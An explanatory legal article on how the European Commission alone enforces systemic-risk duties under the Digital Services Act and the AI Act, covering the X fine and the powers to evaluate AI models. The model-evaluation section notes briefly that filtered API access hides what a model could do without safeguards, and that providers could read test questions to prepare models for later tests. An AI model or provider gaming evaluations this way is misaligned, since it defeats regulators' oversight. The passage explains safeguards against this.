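# The European Commission as sole enforcer of systemic risk rules under the Digital Services Act and the AI Act

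## What the Commission alone enforces and how it got the task

The European Commission is the executive body of the European Union (EU). It proposes EU laws, which the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the 27 member states) then amend and adopt. It also runs the EU's trade policy. National authorities and courts apply most EU law, but in a few fields the Commission enforces the law against companies itself. The long-standing example is competition law, where it investigates and fines firms. Suzanne Vergnolle's *A New European Enforcer?* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) traces these powers to the Treaty of Rome of 1957.

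Two newer laws have widened the exception. The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022), or DSA, sets duties for online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for products that use artificial intelligence and for the large models underneath them. Each law contains duties that only the Commission may enforce, and in both laws these duties centre on "systemic risk". Companies assess that risk first, and the Commission supervises their work. If a very large platform neglects those duties and the harm falls mainly in Poland, the Polish regulator can ask the Commission to look into it but cannot open its own case. The Commission's exclusive role covers only public enforcement, so users can still seek compensation under Article 54 of the DSA for losses caused by a platform's breach.

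### Very large platforms and systemic risk in the DSA

Under the European Union's DSA, an online platform stores material that its users supply and spreads it to the public at their request. This includes social networks and marketplaces where outside traders list their goods, but not web-hosting companies that only store files. A newspaper's comment section usually falls outside the definition because it is a minor feature of another service. Search engines are a separate category, but above a certain size they have the same extra duties as platforms of that size, so "very large platform" here covers both.

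A company joins this group only when its service has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the Commission adopts a decision designating the service under Article 33. The Commission can use the user numbers that services publish every six months or other information, in which case the company has 10 working days to reply. Article 33(4) allows the Commission to designate a service even if the company withholds its numbers. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the Commission must end the designation once the service has been below the threshold for an uninterrupted year.

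Article 34 then requires each very large platform to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that come from the design of its service, from the way the service functions, or from what people do with it. It must do this at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The DSA has no one-sentence definition of systemic risk. It has a list, which every assessment must cover:

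- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, among them privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

Under the third item, a video platform's recommendation system creates a systemic risk if it pushes clips with the wrong polling date in the week before a vote, whether or not any single clip breaks a law. The negative effects can be actual or foreseeable. Severity and probability affect how deep the assessment has to go, but the list sets no minimum amount of harm, and critics object to that breadth. Article 35 requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they identify, for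 instance by changing their recommendation systems, advertising or moderation.

### General-purpose AI models and systemic risk in the AI Act

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The AI Act distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from an AI system, which is roughly the finished product that people use, such as the ChatGPT app. Much of the division of enforcement depends on this distinction.

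Unlike the DSA, the AI Act defines systemic risk. Article 3(65) ties the term to a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. The examples in the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) include a model that makes it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons. Marcelin's examples, damage to democratic processes or to public and economic security, are closer to the DSA's list.

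Risks to an election can therefore fall under both laws. The DSA concerns the effect that a service with a huge audience has on the vote, even if people wrote every post by hand, while the AI Act concerns what a model is capable of, whoever distributes its output.

Models also enter the stricter category differently from platforms. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that total in about twelve days. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, whereas a platform has no extra duties until the Commission has adopted a decision. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a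 model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it.

### How the DSA divides enforcement

By default, Article 56(1) of the European Union's DSA gives the member state where a company has its main EU establishment exclusive powers to supervise it. Only this rule applies to ordinary hosting services and smaller platforms with a base in the EU. The next three paragraphs make exceptions for very large platforms.

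Paragraph 2 gives the Commission exclusive powers over Section 5 of Chapter III (Articles 33 to 43), which applies only to very large platforms. Besides risk assessment and mitigation, the section covers a crisis mechanism (Article 36), a yearly independent audit (Article 37), the duty to offer a version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling (Article 38), a public archive of advertisements (Article 39) and data access for researchers (Article 40). The remaining articles deal with internal compliance staff, transparency reports and the fee platforms pay towards their own supervision.

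Under paragraph 3, the Commission may also enforce every other DSA duty against very large platforms, such as the ban on deceptive interface design (Article 25), the labelling of advertisements (Article 26) and the protection of minors (Article 28). This power is not exclusive. Under paragraph 4, the country where the platform is established may also enforce these duties, but only while the Commission has not opened proceedings for the same infringement. Summaries that give the Commission exclusive power over all the DSA duties of very large platforms are therefore too broad.

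Suppose a designated social network has 60 million EU users and its main establishment in Ireland. If it never examined how its recommendation system affects elections, only the Commission can act. If it makes closing an account much harder than opening one, that may be deceptive design, and either the Irish regulator or the Commission can take the case. Once the Commission opens proceedings, Ireland loses its power over that infringement. If the network had only 20 million users, Ireland alone would deal with the deceptive design, and the network would have no duty to examine its effect on elections. The French regulator has no enforcement power of its own in any of these cases, even if many French users complain.

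Companies with no EU establishment are regulated by the member state where their legal representative is located, with the same exception for very large platforms. If a company fails to appoint a representative, any member state may act against it, and so may the Commission if the company runs a very large platform.

### National coordinators and the Board

Each member state appoints a Digital Services Coordinator, which can be a new or existing authority. The DSA requires coordinators to act with complete independence and gives them powers to investigate companies, order an end to infringements and impose fines. Coordinators play a supporting role in enforcing the systemic-risk duties of very large platforms. *Navigating the Complexities of the DSA's Enforcement Framework* (Mattioli, 2025) describes how they do so: a coordinator that suspects an infringement can ask the Commission to assess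 it, coordinators must hand over relevant information when the Commission investigates, and their officials help with inspections on request.

The coordinator in the country of establishment has the additional task of informing the Commission when a service seems to have passed 45 million users. Under Article 34(3) it can also demand the documents behind a platform's risk assessment, but it cannot enforce the duty to carry one out.

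The coordinators meet in the European Board for Digital Services. The Commission chairs the Board but has no vote, and, as Mattioli notes, the Board has no binding powers. It issues opinions, helps analyse the platforms' reports and audit results, and publishes a yearly report on the most prominent systemic risks under the DSA. Under Article 36, however, the Commission needs the Board's recommendation before it can order very large platforms to take emergency measures in a crisis, such as a serious threat to public health.

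### The AI Act reserves a whole chapter

Article 88 of the AI Act is simpler. It gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V, which contains all the Act's rules for providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission entrusts this work to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. National authorities supervise most AI systems, so Marcelin calls the overall arrangement a hybrid.

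The Commission's exclusive powers extend to smaller companies under the AI Act than under the DSA. Article 53 of the AI Act binds nearly every provider of a general-purpose model, mainly to document the model and have a copyright policy, with some relief for open-source releases. Article 55 adds evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity duties for models with systemic risk. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, which contains both articles. A small French company with a modest general-purpose model therefore answers to the Commission for that model, while a small French social network answers to France's Digital Services Coordinator. If the Commission does not act on a breach of Chapter V, or of Section 5 of the DSA, no other public authority can enforce the rules instead.

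In July 2026 the Commission's share grew. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, rewrote Article 75(1) of the AI Act and made the AI Office exclusively competent for two groups of AI systems. One consists of systems whose developer, or a company in the same group, also developed the model inside. ChatGPT is the obvious case. The AI Office could already supervise such systems under the original Act, but not to the exclusion of everyone else. If an unrelated firm builds a tool on OpenAI's model, national authorities normally supervise that tool. There are exceptions even where model and system have the same developer:

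- systems related to products under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide;
- systems for the administration of justice.

The second group consists of AI systems that are themselves very large platforms or are part of one, so both laws apply to them. Recital 32 of the omnibus makes the platform's own DSA risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing the AI system, although the AI Office can still investigate afterwards. Under the same recital, the authorities may use evidence obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which is an odd restriction when the same institution enforces both.

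A national authority that has good reason to suspect a breach in either group can still send the AI Office a reasoned request to act. The AI Office then has four months to announce whether it will do so and, if not, explain why.

### How the powers came to the Commission

The member states proposed making the Commission the sole enforcer for very large platforms, according to Jan-Ole Harfst, Tobias Mast and Wolfgang Schulz in *Independence as a Desideratum* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The Commission's own draft of the DSA, published on 15 December 2020, gave national coordinators the primary role, even in enforcing these platforms' duties to manage systemic risk (Article 40(1)). Under Articles 50 and 51, the Commission could intervene later, if an infringement was suspected or found. The Council's 2021 version added Article 44a(1a), which gave the Commission "exclusive powers" over the obligations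 of very large platforms. Its counterpart in the final law is Article 56(2).

Wagner (2021), in *A first impression of regulatory powers in the Digital Services Act*, read the same draft very differently about three weeks after it came out. He thought it already made the Commission the only "regulator with teeth", because the Commission could investigate, accept binding commitments and impose large fines, and had only to consult an advisory Board first. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, since Wagner was describing how much the Commission could do once it had taken up a case, while Harfst, Mast and Schulz ask who got the case in the first place. The later account is the better guide on exclusivity, because the Council would have had little reason to write exclusive powers into the draft if it had already shut the national authorities out.

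Commentators usually cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, to explain why governments gave up a power that the draft had offered them. Complaints against the biggest technology companies under that law went to the authority in the country of their EU headquarters, often Ireland, and Wagner describes the Irish regulator as overwhelmed and slow. Vergnolle also sees the DSA's design as a lesson from the GDPR. Harfst, Mast and Schulz more cautiously name fear of captured national regulators and a wish for an enforcer big enough to face companies of this size as possible motives. The explanation is plausible, but commentators are inferring the Council's thinking, and Article 56 gives no reason. Inside the Commission, the job went to DG Connect, the digital policy department, whose staff had just finished negotiating the law.

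The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which the Commission alone enforces, came about differently. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems according to the risk of their intended use and had no such chapter. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to European Sources Online, a database of EU documents, the Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, too soon for ChatGPT to have shaped it. That text already had a brief section on general-purpose AI systems but left most of the detail for later. Parliament's position followed on 14 June 2023 and added duties for what it called foundation models. The final negotiations, which ended in a deal on 9 December 2023, produced the present chapter, including the upper tier for systemic risk. The rules on models that the Commission now enforces were therefore added after ChatGPT, though officials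 had begun to worry about general-purpose AI somewhat earlier.

Article 88 took away no power that national authorities had been using, because none had supervised models under the Act before. The omnibus, which the Commission itself proposed in November 2025, does take away powers that national authorities held at least on paper. In many countries, those powers may have meant little in practice. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and contact points for the AI Act, but Marcelin reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list of contact points had only eight entries out of 27.

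With the omnibus in force, the division looks like this:

| Duties | Legal basis | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Extra duties of very large platforms, including assessment of systemic risk (DSA Articles 33–43) | DSA Article 56(2) | Commission alone |
| All other DSA duties of very large platforms | DSA Article 56(3) and (4) | Commission, or the country of establishment while the Commission has opened no proceedings for the same infringement |
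| DSA duties of smaller services | DSA Article 56(1) | Country of establishment alone |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models, with or without systemic risk (AI Act Chapter V) | AI Act Article 88 | Commission alone, through the AI Office |
| AI systems whose developer also made the model, with exceptions, and AI systems that are or sit inside very large platforms | AI Act Article 75(1), as amended in 2026 | AI Office alone, for providers and for deployers in the same group |
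| Most other AI systems | AI Act, general rules on market surveillance | National authorities |

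## How the Commission investigates and fines very large platforms

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Outsiders can read the Commission's reasoning, so the case shows most of the procedure. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) is 183 pages long, with some figures blacked out. *EU Decision Behind €120M Fine on Musk's X Released by US Lawmakers* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that a committee of the US House of Representatives obtained the decision by subpoena and released it in late January 2026. The Commission published it months later, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published*.

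### From first questions to formal proceedings

Articles 65 to 83 of the DSA set out the procedure. The Commission can start investigating before it opens a formal case, on its own initiative or because a Digital Services Coordinator has asked it to. It usually starts by requesting information under Article 67, either from the company or from anyone else who may know about the suspected infringement through their business, including the platform's auditor.

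A company faces no penalty for ignoring a simple request for information, but the Commission can fine a company that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the Commission requests the information by decision, it can also fine the company for missing the deadline and impose a daily penalty until the company answers. The company can challenge that decision in court.

X's extra duties as a very large platform began on 28 August 2023. Its first risk assessment was due that day and reached the Commission on 14 September. By then, officials had already written to ask about risks to elections. The Commission sent its first request for information on 12 October. It sent six simple requests in about twenty months, and X answered them all.

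On 18 December 2023 the Commission opened proceedings against X under Article 66 of the Digital Services Act. It can do this on suspicion alone, without finding a breach. It must notify the company, the Board and all the national coordinators, and national authorities then lose their power over the same infringements. Ireland could therefore no longer act on the verification badge or X's handling of reports of illegal content. The Commission later fined X over the badge and two other breaches, concerning its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Ireland never had power over the last two, because only the Commission enforces those duties. National courts must not contradict a Commission decision, and they should avoid rulings that could conflict with one it is considering.

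Besides the conduct for which X was eventually fined, the proceedings concerned reports of illegal content and X's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. The 2025 decision, which imposed the first DSA fine, fines X for one deceptive design and two failures of transparency. It makes no finding on the reports of illegal content or the systemic risk duties.

The DSA sets no deadline for the Commission to finish a case, but it does set a five-year limitation period for penalties, which starts when the infringement ends. Each request for information, inspection or opening of proceedings restarts this period, up to a maximum of ten years in total, not counting time spent in court.

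### Interviews, inspections and access to algorithms

The Commission may interview anyone who consents and record the conversation (Article 68). Under Article 69, its officials can also enter a company's premises, copy its records, seal rooms, question staff and demand explanations of its algorithms. If the Commission has ordered the inspection by decision, the company must submit to it, and national police can help if it resists. If national law requires a judge to authorise police help, the judge checks that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may not question whether the inspection is necessary, which only the EU's Court of Justice can review.

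Under Article 72, the Commission can also order a platform to give it access to databases and algorithms, explain them, and keep relevant documents. It may appoint outside experts to help, which matters when the evidence is code or very large datasets.

The Commission needed little of this against X. It relied on the requests for information, interviews, other people's studies and its own tests of the site, and it met X's representatives four times between January and April 2024. The decision's account of the procedure mentions no inspection. In *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, Fabbri (2026) notes that the Commission called the infringements "self-explanatory", and suggests that a harder case, such as proving that TikTok's feed is addictive, may need tools that the Commission did not use here. That seems right, because outsiders can time a search of an advertising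 archive but cannot see how a feed ranks videos.

### Interim measures and commitments

Before it decides a case, the Commission can order interim measures under Article 70 if the matter is urgent and users risk serious damage. It needs only a prima facie finding (evidence of a breach that looks sufficient at first sight). The order must have an end date, but the Commission can renew it.

The company can offer commitments. If the Commission thinks they would ensure compliance, it makes them binding under Article 71 and declares that it has no further grounds for action. TikTok and AliExpress have closed parts of their cases this way. The Commission can reopen a case if the facts change materially, if the company breaks its commitments, or if it supplied incomplete or misleading information to get them accepted. The maximum fine for breaking a binding commitment is the same as for breaching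 the DSA.

### Preliminary findings and the company's reply

Before it can find a breach or impose a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. The company has at least 14 days to respond and a right to see the Commission's file, except for confidential information and internal documents. The Commission may base its final decision only on objections the company has had a chance to answer (Article 79).

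X received its preliminary findings in July 2024. Its first deadline was 9 August, but the Commission extended it twice, to 26 September. The Commission gave X the documents it had cited in its findings, but showed the complete file only to named outside lawyers and experts, in a room on its own premises, for five working days. X's advisers used all five days and then asked for copies of everything that was not confidential. The Commission refused most of this request as too broad but released 33 more documents. It admitted handing over one document late, which it attributed to a clerical error.

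The Board must also give its views, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of them. In this case the Board, which consists of the national coordinators, commented on the accusation on 9 August 2024, almost seven weeks before X's defence arrived. Article 66 does not require the Commission to ask the Board again.

More than 14 months passed between X's reply and the decision. In February 2025, X asked for feedback on its arguments. The Commission answered two days later that its investigation was continuing and that it was available for discussions.

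### The three breaches

**The verification badge.** Before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, a blue checkmark told readers that the company had confirmed who was behind an account. X began selling the checkmark to subscribers, but kept its appearance and the word "verified". Fabbri picks out the main evidence:

- X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application;
- X gave subscribers' replies greater prominence, and more of it to those who paid more;
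- a reader needed three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page to find out what the checkmark now meant.

The Commission concluded that the badge violated Article 25 by deceiving users about which accounts were authentic. X replied that people generally knew about the change, that the Commission's survey evidence was weak and that Twitter's old scheme had also been flawed. Between May and September 2025, X displayed a banner explaining the badge, which by X's count received over 90 million impressions. The Commission thought this was not enough, because each user saw the banner once while the misleading design stayed in place.

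Article 39 of the Digital Services Act requires a public archive of advertisements that people can search by several criteria at once and that software can query automatically. X's version made users enter a single country, the name of a single advertiser and a period, so a journalist could not use it to find out who was paying for advertisements about an election.

The tool was also slow. The Commission found that it made the user's browser check for a result exactly 100 times, at two seconds a check, so even an empty report took 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The archive was incomplete. A French research institute looked for advertisements that a sample of French users had seen in 2023 and 2024 and found only 58% of them in the archive. The Commission's own research supported that result. Automated queries returned an error message, even on a paid plan.

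**Access for researchers.** Under Article 40(12) of the DSA, platforms must give qualifying researchers who study systemic risks, as the Act defines them, access to public data without undue delay. For the first months, X offered them a commercial data service costing up to $5,000 and an unpublicised email address, through which it approved nobody. It later introduced an application form, but approved no one before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of applications by May. It rejected some researchers who were studying risks in the EU only because they were based outside it. Successful applicants got a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of the monthly allowance under Twitter's old academic programme. X's terms also banned scraping, the automated copying of public pages. X argued that, without guidance from the Commission, it had struck a reasonable balance between researchers'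 access and its own interests.

The evidence is strongest on the archive, since anyone could repeat most of the tests. The badge finding depends more on a judgement about what people think a blue checkmark means, so X's objections to the survey are stronger there. The researcher-access breach is the most closely related of the three to systemic risk, and the European Commission treated it as more serious because it made X's compliance with Articles 34 and 35 harder to supervise.

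### Why Elon Musk was an addressee

The Commission addressed its decision to X's Dublin company, to two American parent companies (X Holdings Corp. and X.AI Holdings Corp.) and to Musk personally. Each of the four is liable for the whole fine, so the Commission can collect it from any of them.

The argument depends on the meaning of "provider", because the DSA puts its duties and fines on the provider of a service but never defines the term. The Commission read it as the whole economic unit behind the service, whatever its legal form. It borrowed this idea from competition law, where, under the case law, a company that owns all of another is presumed to have decisive influence over it unless the owner can show otherwise. This presumption covers the corporate chain, because X.AI Holdings owns all of X Holdings, which owns the Dublin company through further subsidiaries.

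Because Musk was only a majority shareholder at the top of that chain, the European Commission added evidence of actual control. X had written that he "ultimately controls" X Holdings. He had announced the new checkmarks in his own posts in November 2022, and a February 2023 post suggested that he was personally involved in ending free access to Twitter's data. Those changes led to two of the three breaches.

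X objected that the Commission had designated only the Dublin company as the provider of a very large platform, and that such a decision binds only its addressee. It also pointed out that the DSA's drafters had chosen the word "provider" over "undertaking", the term in competition law. The Commission replied that the DSA defines turnover, the basis for fines, by reference to an undertaking. That is a good argument about how to calculate the maximum fine, but it supports holding an individual liable less directly. On individual liability, the Commission relies mainly on the law's purpose, arguing that a subsidiary cannot comply if somebody above it makes the decisions. The preliminary findings also went to Musk, who neither responded to them nor asked to see the file.

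### The ceilings on fines and daily penalties

The DSA sets three ceilings on financial penalties. The table applies them to an invented company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion in the preceding financial year.

| Sanction | What it is for | Ceiling | Invented company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fine, Article 74(1) | Breaching the DSA, interim measures or binding commitments | 6% of total worldwide annual turnover | €1.2 billion |
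| Procedural fine, Article 74(2) | Misleading information, refusing an inspection, refusing access to algorithms | 1% of total annual income or worldwide turnover | €200 million |
| Periodic penalty, Article 76(1) | Forcing a company to obey a decision | 5% of average daily income or turnover, for each day | €2.74 million a day |

The last row depends on how Article 76 is read. For each day of delay, it allows a penalty of up to 5% of a company's "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" in the previous financial year. The more sensible reading applies "average daily" to turnover as well as income, as EU competition law does for the same kind of penalty. Dividing €20 billion by 365 gives €54.8 million a day, and 5% of that is €2.74 million. At this rate, daily penalties would take 438 days to match the maximum main fine. If "average daily" applied only to income, the penalty could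 reach 5% of a whole year's turnover every day. For this company that would be €1 billion a day, and the total would pass the maximum main fine on the second day.

Both fines require intention or negligence. Because they are based on turnover, a company that makes a loss can still face a large fine. In the X decision, the Commission interpreted "the preceding year" as the year before the decision, not the year in which the breach began, so the ceiling rises during the case if the company's turnover is growing. It also applied the 6% limit to each breach separately. Under that approach, the Commission could fine the invented company up to €3.6 billion for three breaches, and more if it belonged to a larger group.

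### How the Commission arrived at €120 million

Article 74(4) tells the Commission to consider the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of an infringement. There is no formula. The European Commission went through the factors as follows:

- **Nature.** It called the badge breach particularly serious, because it harmed users directly. The other two were serious, but harmed users only indirectly by obstructing researchers and supervisors.
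- **Gravity.** X had between 94 and 109 million monthly users in the EU, more than twice the threshold for a very large platform. The fine also had to deter a group of this size, and the Commission took account of what X might have earned from selling badges and charging researchers.
- **Duration.** All three breaches had lasted at least 27 months and were continuing.
- **Recurrence.** This did not apply, as X had no earlier DSA decision against it.

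The Commission found no aggravating circumstances and one mitigating circumstance, which was that the law was new and this was the first decision of its kind. X had argued that the novelty of the rules and their vague wording ruled out any fine. The Commission replied that accepting this argument would in effect postpone the law, and that X must have known it was not complying.

The Commission then set the fines at €45 million for the badge, €35 million for the archive and €40 million for researcher access. The decision does not explain how the factors led to these figures, and states no starting amount, percentage for gravity or discount for novelty. The Commission relied on competition rulings that allow it to state only the factors it considered when it has issued no guidelines. Other platforms can therefore learn from the decision which factors count, but cannot use it to estimate their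 own fines.

It is also impossible to tell how close X's fines came to the maximum. The decision does not disclose the turnover of X Holdings, and X supplied no figure for the combined turnover of the businesses Musk controls. The Commission states that the three fines together are below 6% of X Holdings' turnover, so that turnover was more than €2 billion. For the invented company, €120 million would be 0.6% of turnover, a tenth of the maximum for a single breach.

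### Orders, the action plan and the last resort

A decision that finds a breach must also order the company to end it. X had 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would fix the badge and 90 working days to do so. The Commission wanted X to either verify users reliably or stop calling them verified, and to explain the badge more clearly.

The other two breaches are subject to stricter rules because they concern the extra duties of very large platforms. Under Article 75, the company must write an action plan that includes an independent audit of whether it carries the plan out. X had 90 working days to send its plan to the Commission, the Board and the national coordinators. The Board then has a month to give an opinion, and the Commission has another month to accept or reject the plan. Six months or more can therefore pass between the fine and an approved remedy, and researchers may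 still be waiting for data in the meantime.

The Commission could impose periodic penalties if X missed these deadlines or carried out its plan badly. The decision includes this warning but does not set an amount.

The last resort is to restrict access to the service temporarily, which the Commission cannot do itself. Under Article 82, it must first have exhausted its other powers under the DSA, and the infringement must persist and cause serious harm that no other power under EU or national law could prevent. A slow advertising archive is very unlikely to meet these conditions. If they are met, the Commission gives interested parties at least 14 working days to comment. It then asks the coordinator in the company's country of establishment to seek the restriction from a national court, which for X would be an Irish court.

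### X's appeal

In February 2026 X announced that it had challenged the fine at the EU's General Court, which hears such cases first. X complained of an "incomplete and superficial investigation", a strained reading of the DSA, and breaches of its rights of defence that suggested bias, according to TAG24's *Elon Musk's X appeals EU's 120-million-euro fine over alleged online content violations*. The applicants include Musk and several X companies, according to court listings cited in Dagens' *Musk and X challenge record €120 million EU fine*.

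Under Article 81, the judges may uphold, annul, reduce or increase the fine. A company that appeals must still cover the fine by its due date, three months after notification, but X could do this with a financial guarantee or a provisional payment instead of a final one.

The case was still pending in late September 2026, when the US Justice Department applied to intervene on X's side. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying it had "a solid case" and would defend it in court. Until the court rules, the Commission's broad reading of "provider", its separate ceiling for each breach and its way of setting fines remain its own interpretation of the law.

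### The fee that pays for supervision

Very large platforms pay for this work through a yearly supervisory fee under Article 43 of the DSA. The Commission estimates the cost of its DSA supervision and divides it among the companies in proportion to their average monthly users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the preceding year. Meta and TikTok have challenged the calculation in court.

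The fee is based on net income, which is roughly profit, rather than on turnover, as the fines are. If the invented company earned €4 billion on its €20 billion of sales, its fee could not exceed €2 million. In a year with no profit it would pay no fee, although the Commission could still fine it up to €1.2 billion for a breach.

In its defence, X argued that the ceiling on its fine should depend only on the Dublin company, because the European Commission had addressed the decision setting X's 2023 fee to that company alone. The Commission answered that separate rules govern the fee and the ceiling on the fine, and that X had misdescribed how the Commission calculated the fee. Article 91 requires the Commission to report by February 2027 on how the fee has worked.

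## How the Commission investigates and fines AI model providers

Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. A provider that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a reference site on the Act. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so the later deadline does not apply to it. Until 2 August 2027, the Commission may be able to act over a company's current model but not over an older one that the company still sells.

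Articles 90 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act give the European Commission its powers to investigate and fine AI model providers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted under the Act on 20 July, sets out the detailed procedure. The regulation took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Public reports up to early December 2026 mention no completed case against a provider, so there is not yet a decision like the one against X to show how the Commission uses these powers in practice.

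### Requests, evaluations and orders

Under Article 91 the Commission can request the documentation that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information it needs to check compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

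Article 92 allows the Commission to test the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can do so in two situations:

- the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to establish whether the provider complies;
- it wants to investigate the systemic risks, in the AI Act's sense, of a model in the stricter category.

The Commission must ask for documents before it can test an ordinary general-purpose model, but it can test a model with systemic risk without asking for them first.

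Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. These requests are effectively orders, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The Act sets no specific threshold for taking a model off the market, although this is a more severe step. The only condition is the general one that any measure must be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably want at least as much evidence for a withdrawal as for risk reduction, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

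A provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding, much as under the DSA.

The European Commission says on its AI Act help desk that "technical compliance dialogues" are its first tool of choice, and that it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient. For a year before August 2026, it held such dialogues without the power to compel answers. For providers that commit to the voluntary Code of Practice, it has said it will focus on whether they keep to the code.

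### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can use these powers on its own initiative, but others can prompt it to act. The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the stricter category. A simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93. By comparison, it has four months to answer a national authority's request about an AI system.

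After an alert, the AI Office must decide whether to act, but it does not have to act. The panel cannot demand information directly from a provider, but the Commission can request information the panel needs for its work, where this is necessary and proportionate. Article 90 does not mention fines, but the Future of Life Institute argues that an alert can lead to one because Article 101 gives the Commission a separate power to punish breaches. This seems right, since it would be strange if the Commission could fine a provider for a breach it discovered alone but not for one that its own advisers had pointed out.

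National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when they need this for their own work, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. If a national authority cannot complete an investigation of a high-risk AI system because it cannot obtain information about the underlying model, it can request that information from the AI Office under Article 75(3). The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, whatever information it considers relevant.

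### How deep the access to a model goes

To get access to a model, the Commission must adopt a decision that sets out the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a provider cannot satisfy the decision with a connection too slow for thousands of test questions.

The most limited form of access is through an application programming interface (API), the channel other companies' software normally uses to send questions to a model. If the AI Office used the API to test whether a model helps people plan cyberattacks, its testers might see only what customers see, with the provider's filters in place. A refusal would show that the safeguards worked on that question, but not what the model could do if someone bypassed them.

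Under Article 2 of the implementing regulation, the Commission can request access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training, which largely determine its behaviour) and the infrastructure that hosts it. Testers may inspect and change the model's internal state while they interact with it. Access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

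The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the testers do. A provider that could read the test questions would learn what the Commission was looking for and could prepare its model for the next round of tests.

The Commission may still struggle to get access to a model when another government objects. Shortly before the powers began, Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president in charge of technology, said that access to models would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026), an AFP report published by Boursorama, describes how the US government had sharply restricted the distribution of Anthropic's Mythos model abroad, and how the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiation before it could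 test the model. An EU official told AFP that the problem could recur. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access, but it cannot lift an American export restriction, so a company caught between the two would have a sympathetic case.

### Who carries out the evaluation

The Commission can do the testing itself or appoint independent experts. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through an ordinary EU procurement procedure, or directly from the scientific panel. Choosing from the panel is quick, but the regulation does not prevent the people who raised an alert from also testing whether it was justified.

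Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider:

- any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider;
- contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months;
- earlier evaluations the expert has done for the Commission.

None of these automatically disqualifies anyone. The Commission may well need that discretion, because people who know how to test the most advanced models have often worked for or with the companies that make them. Experts must also declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security, because stolen model weights would themselves be a systemic risk.

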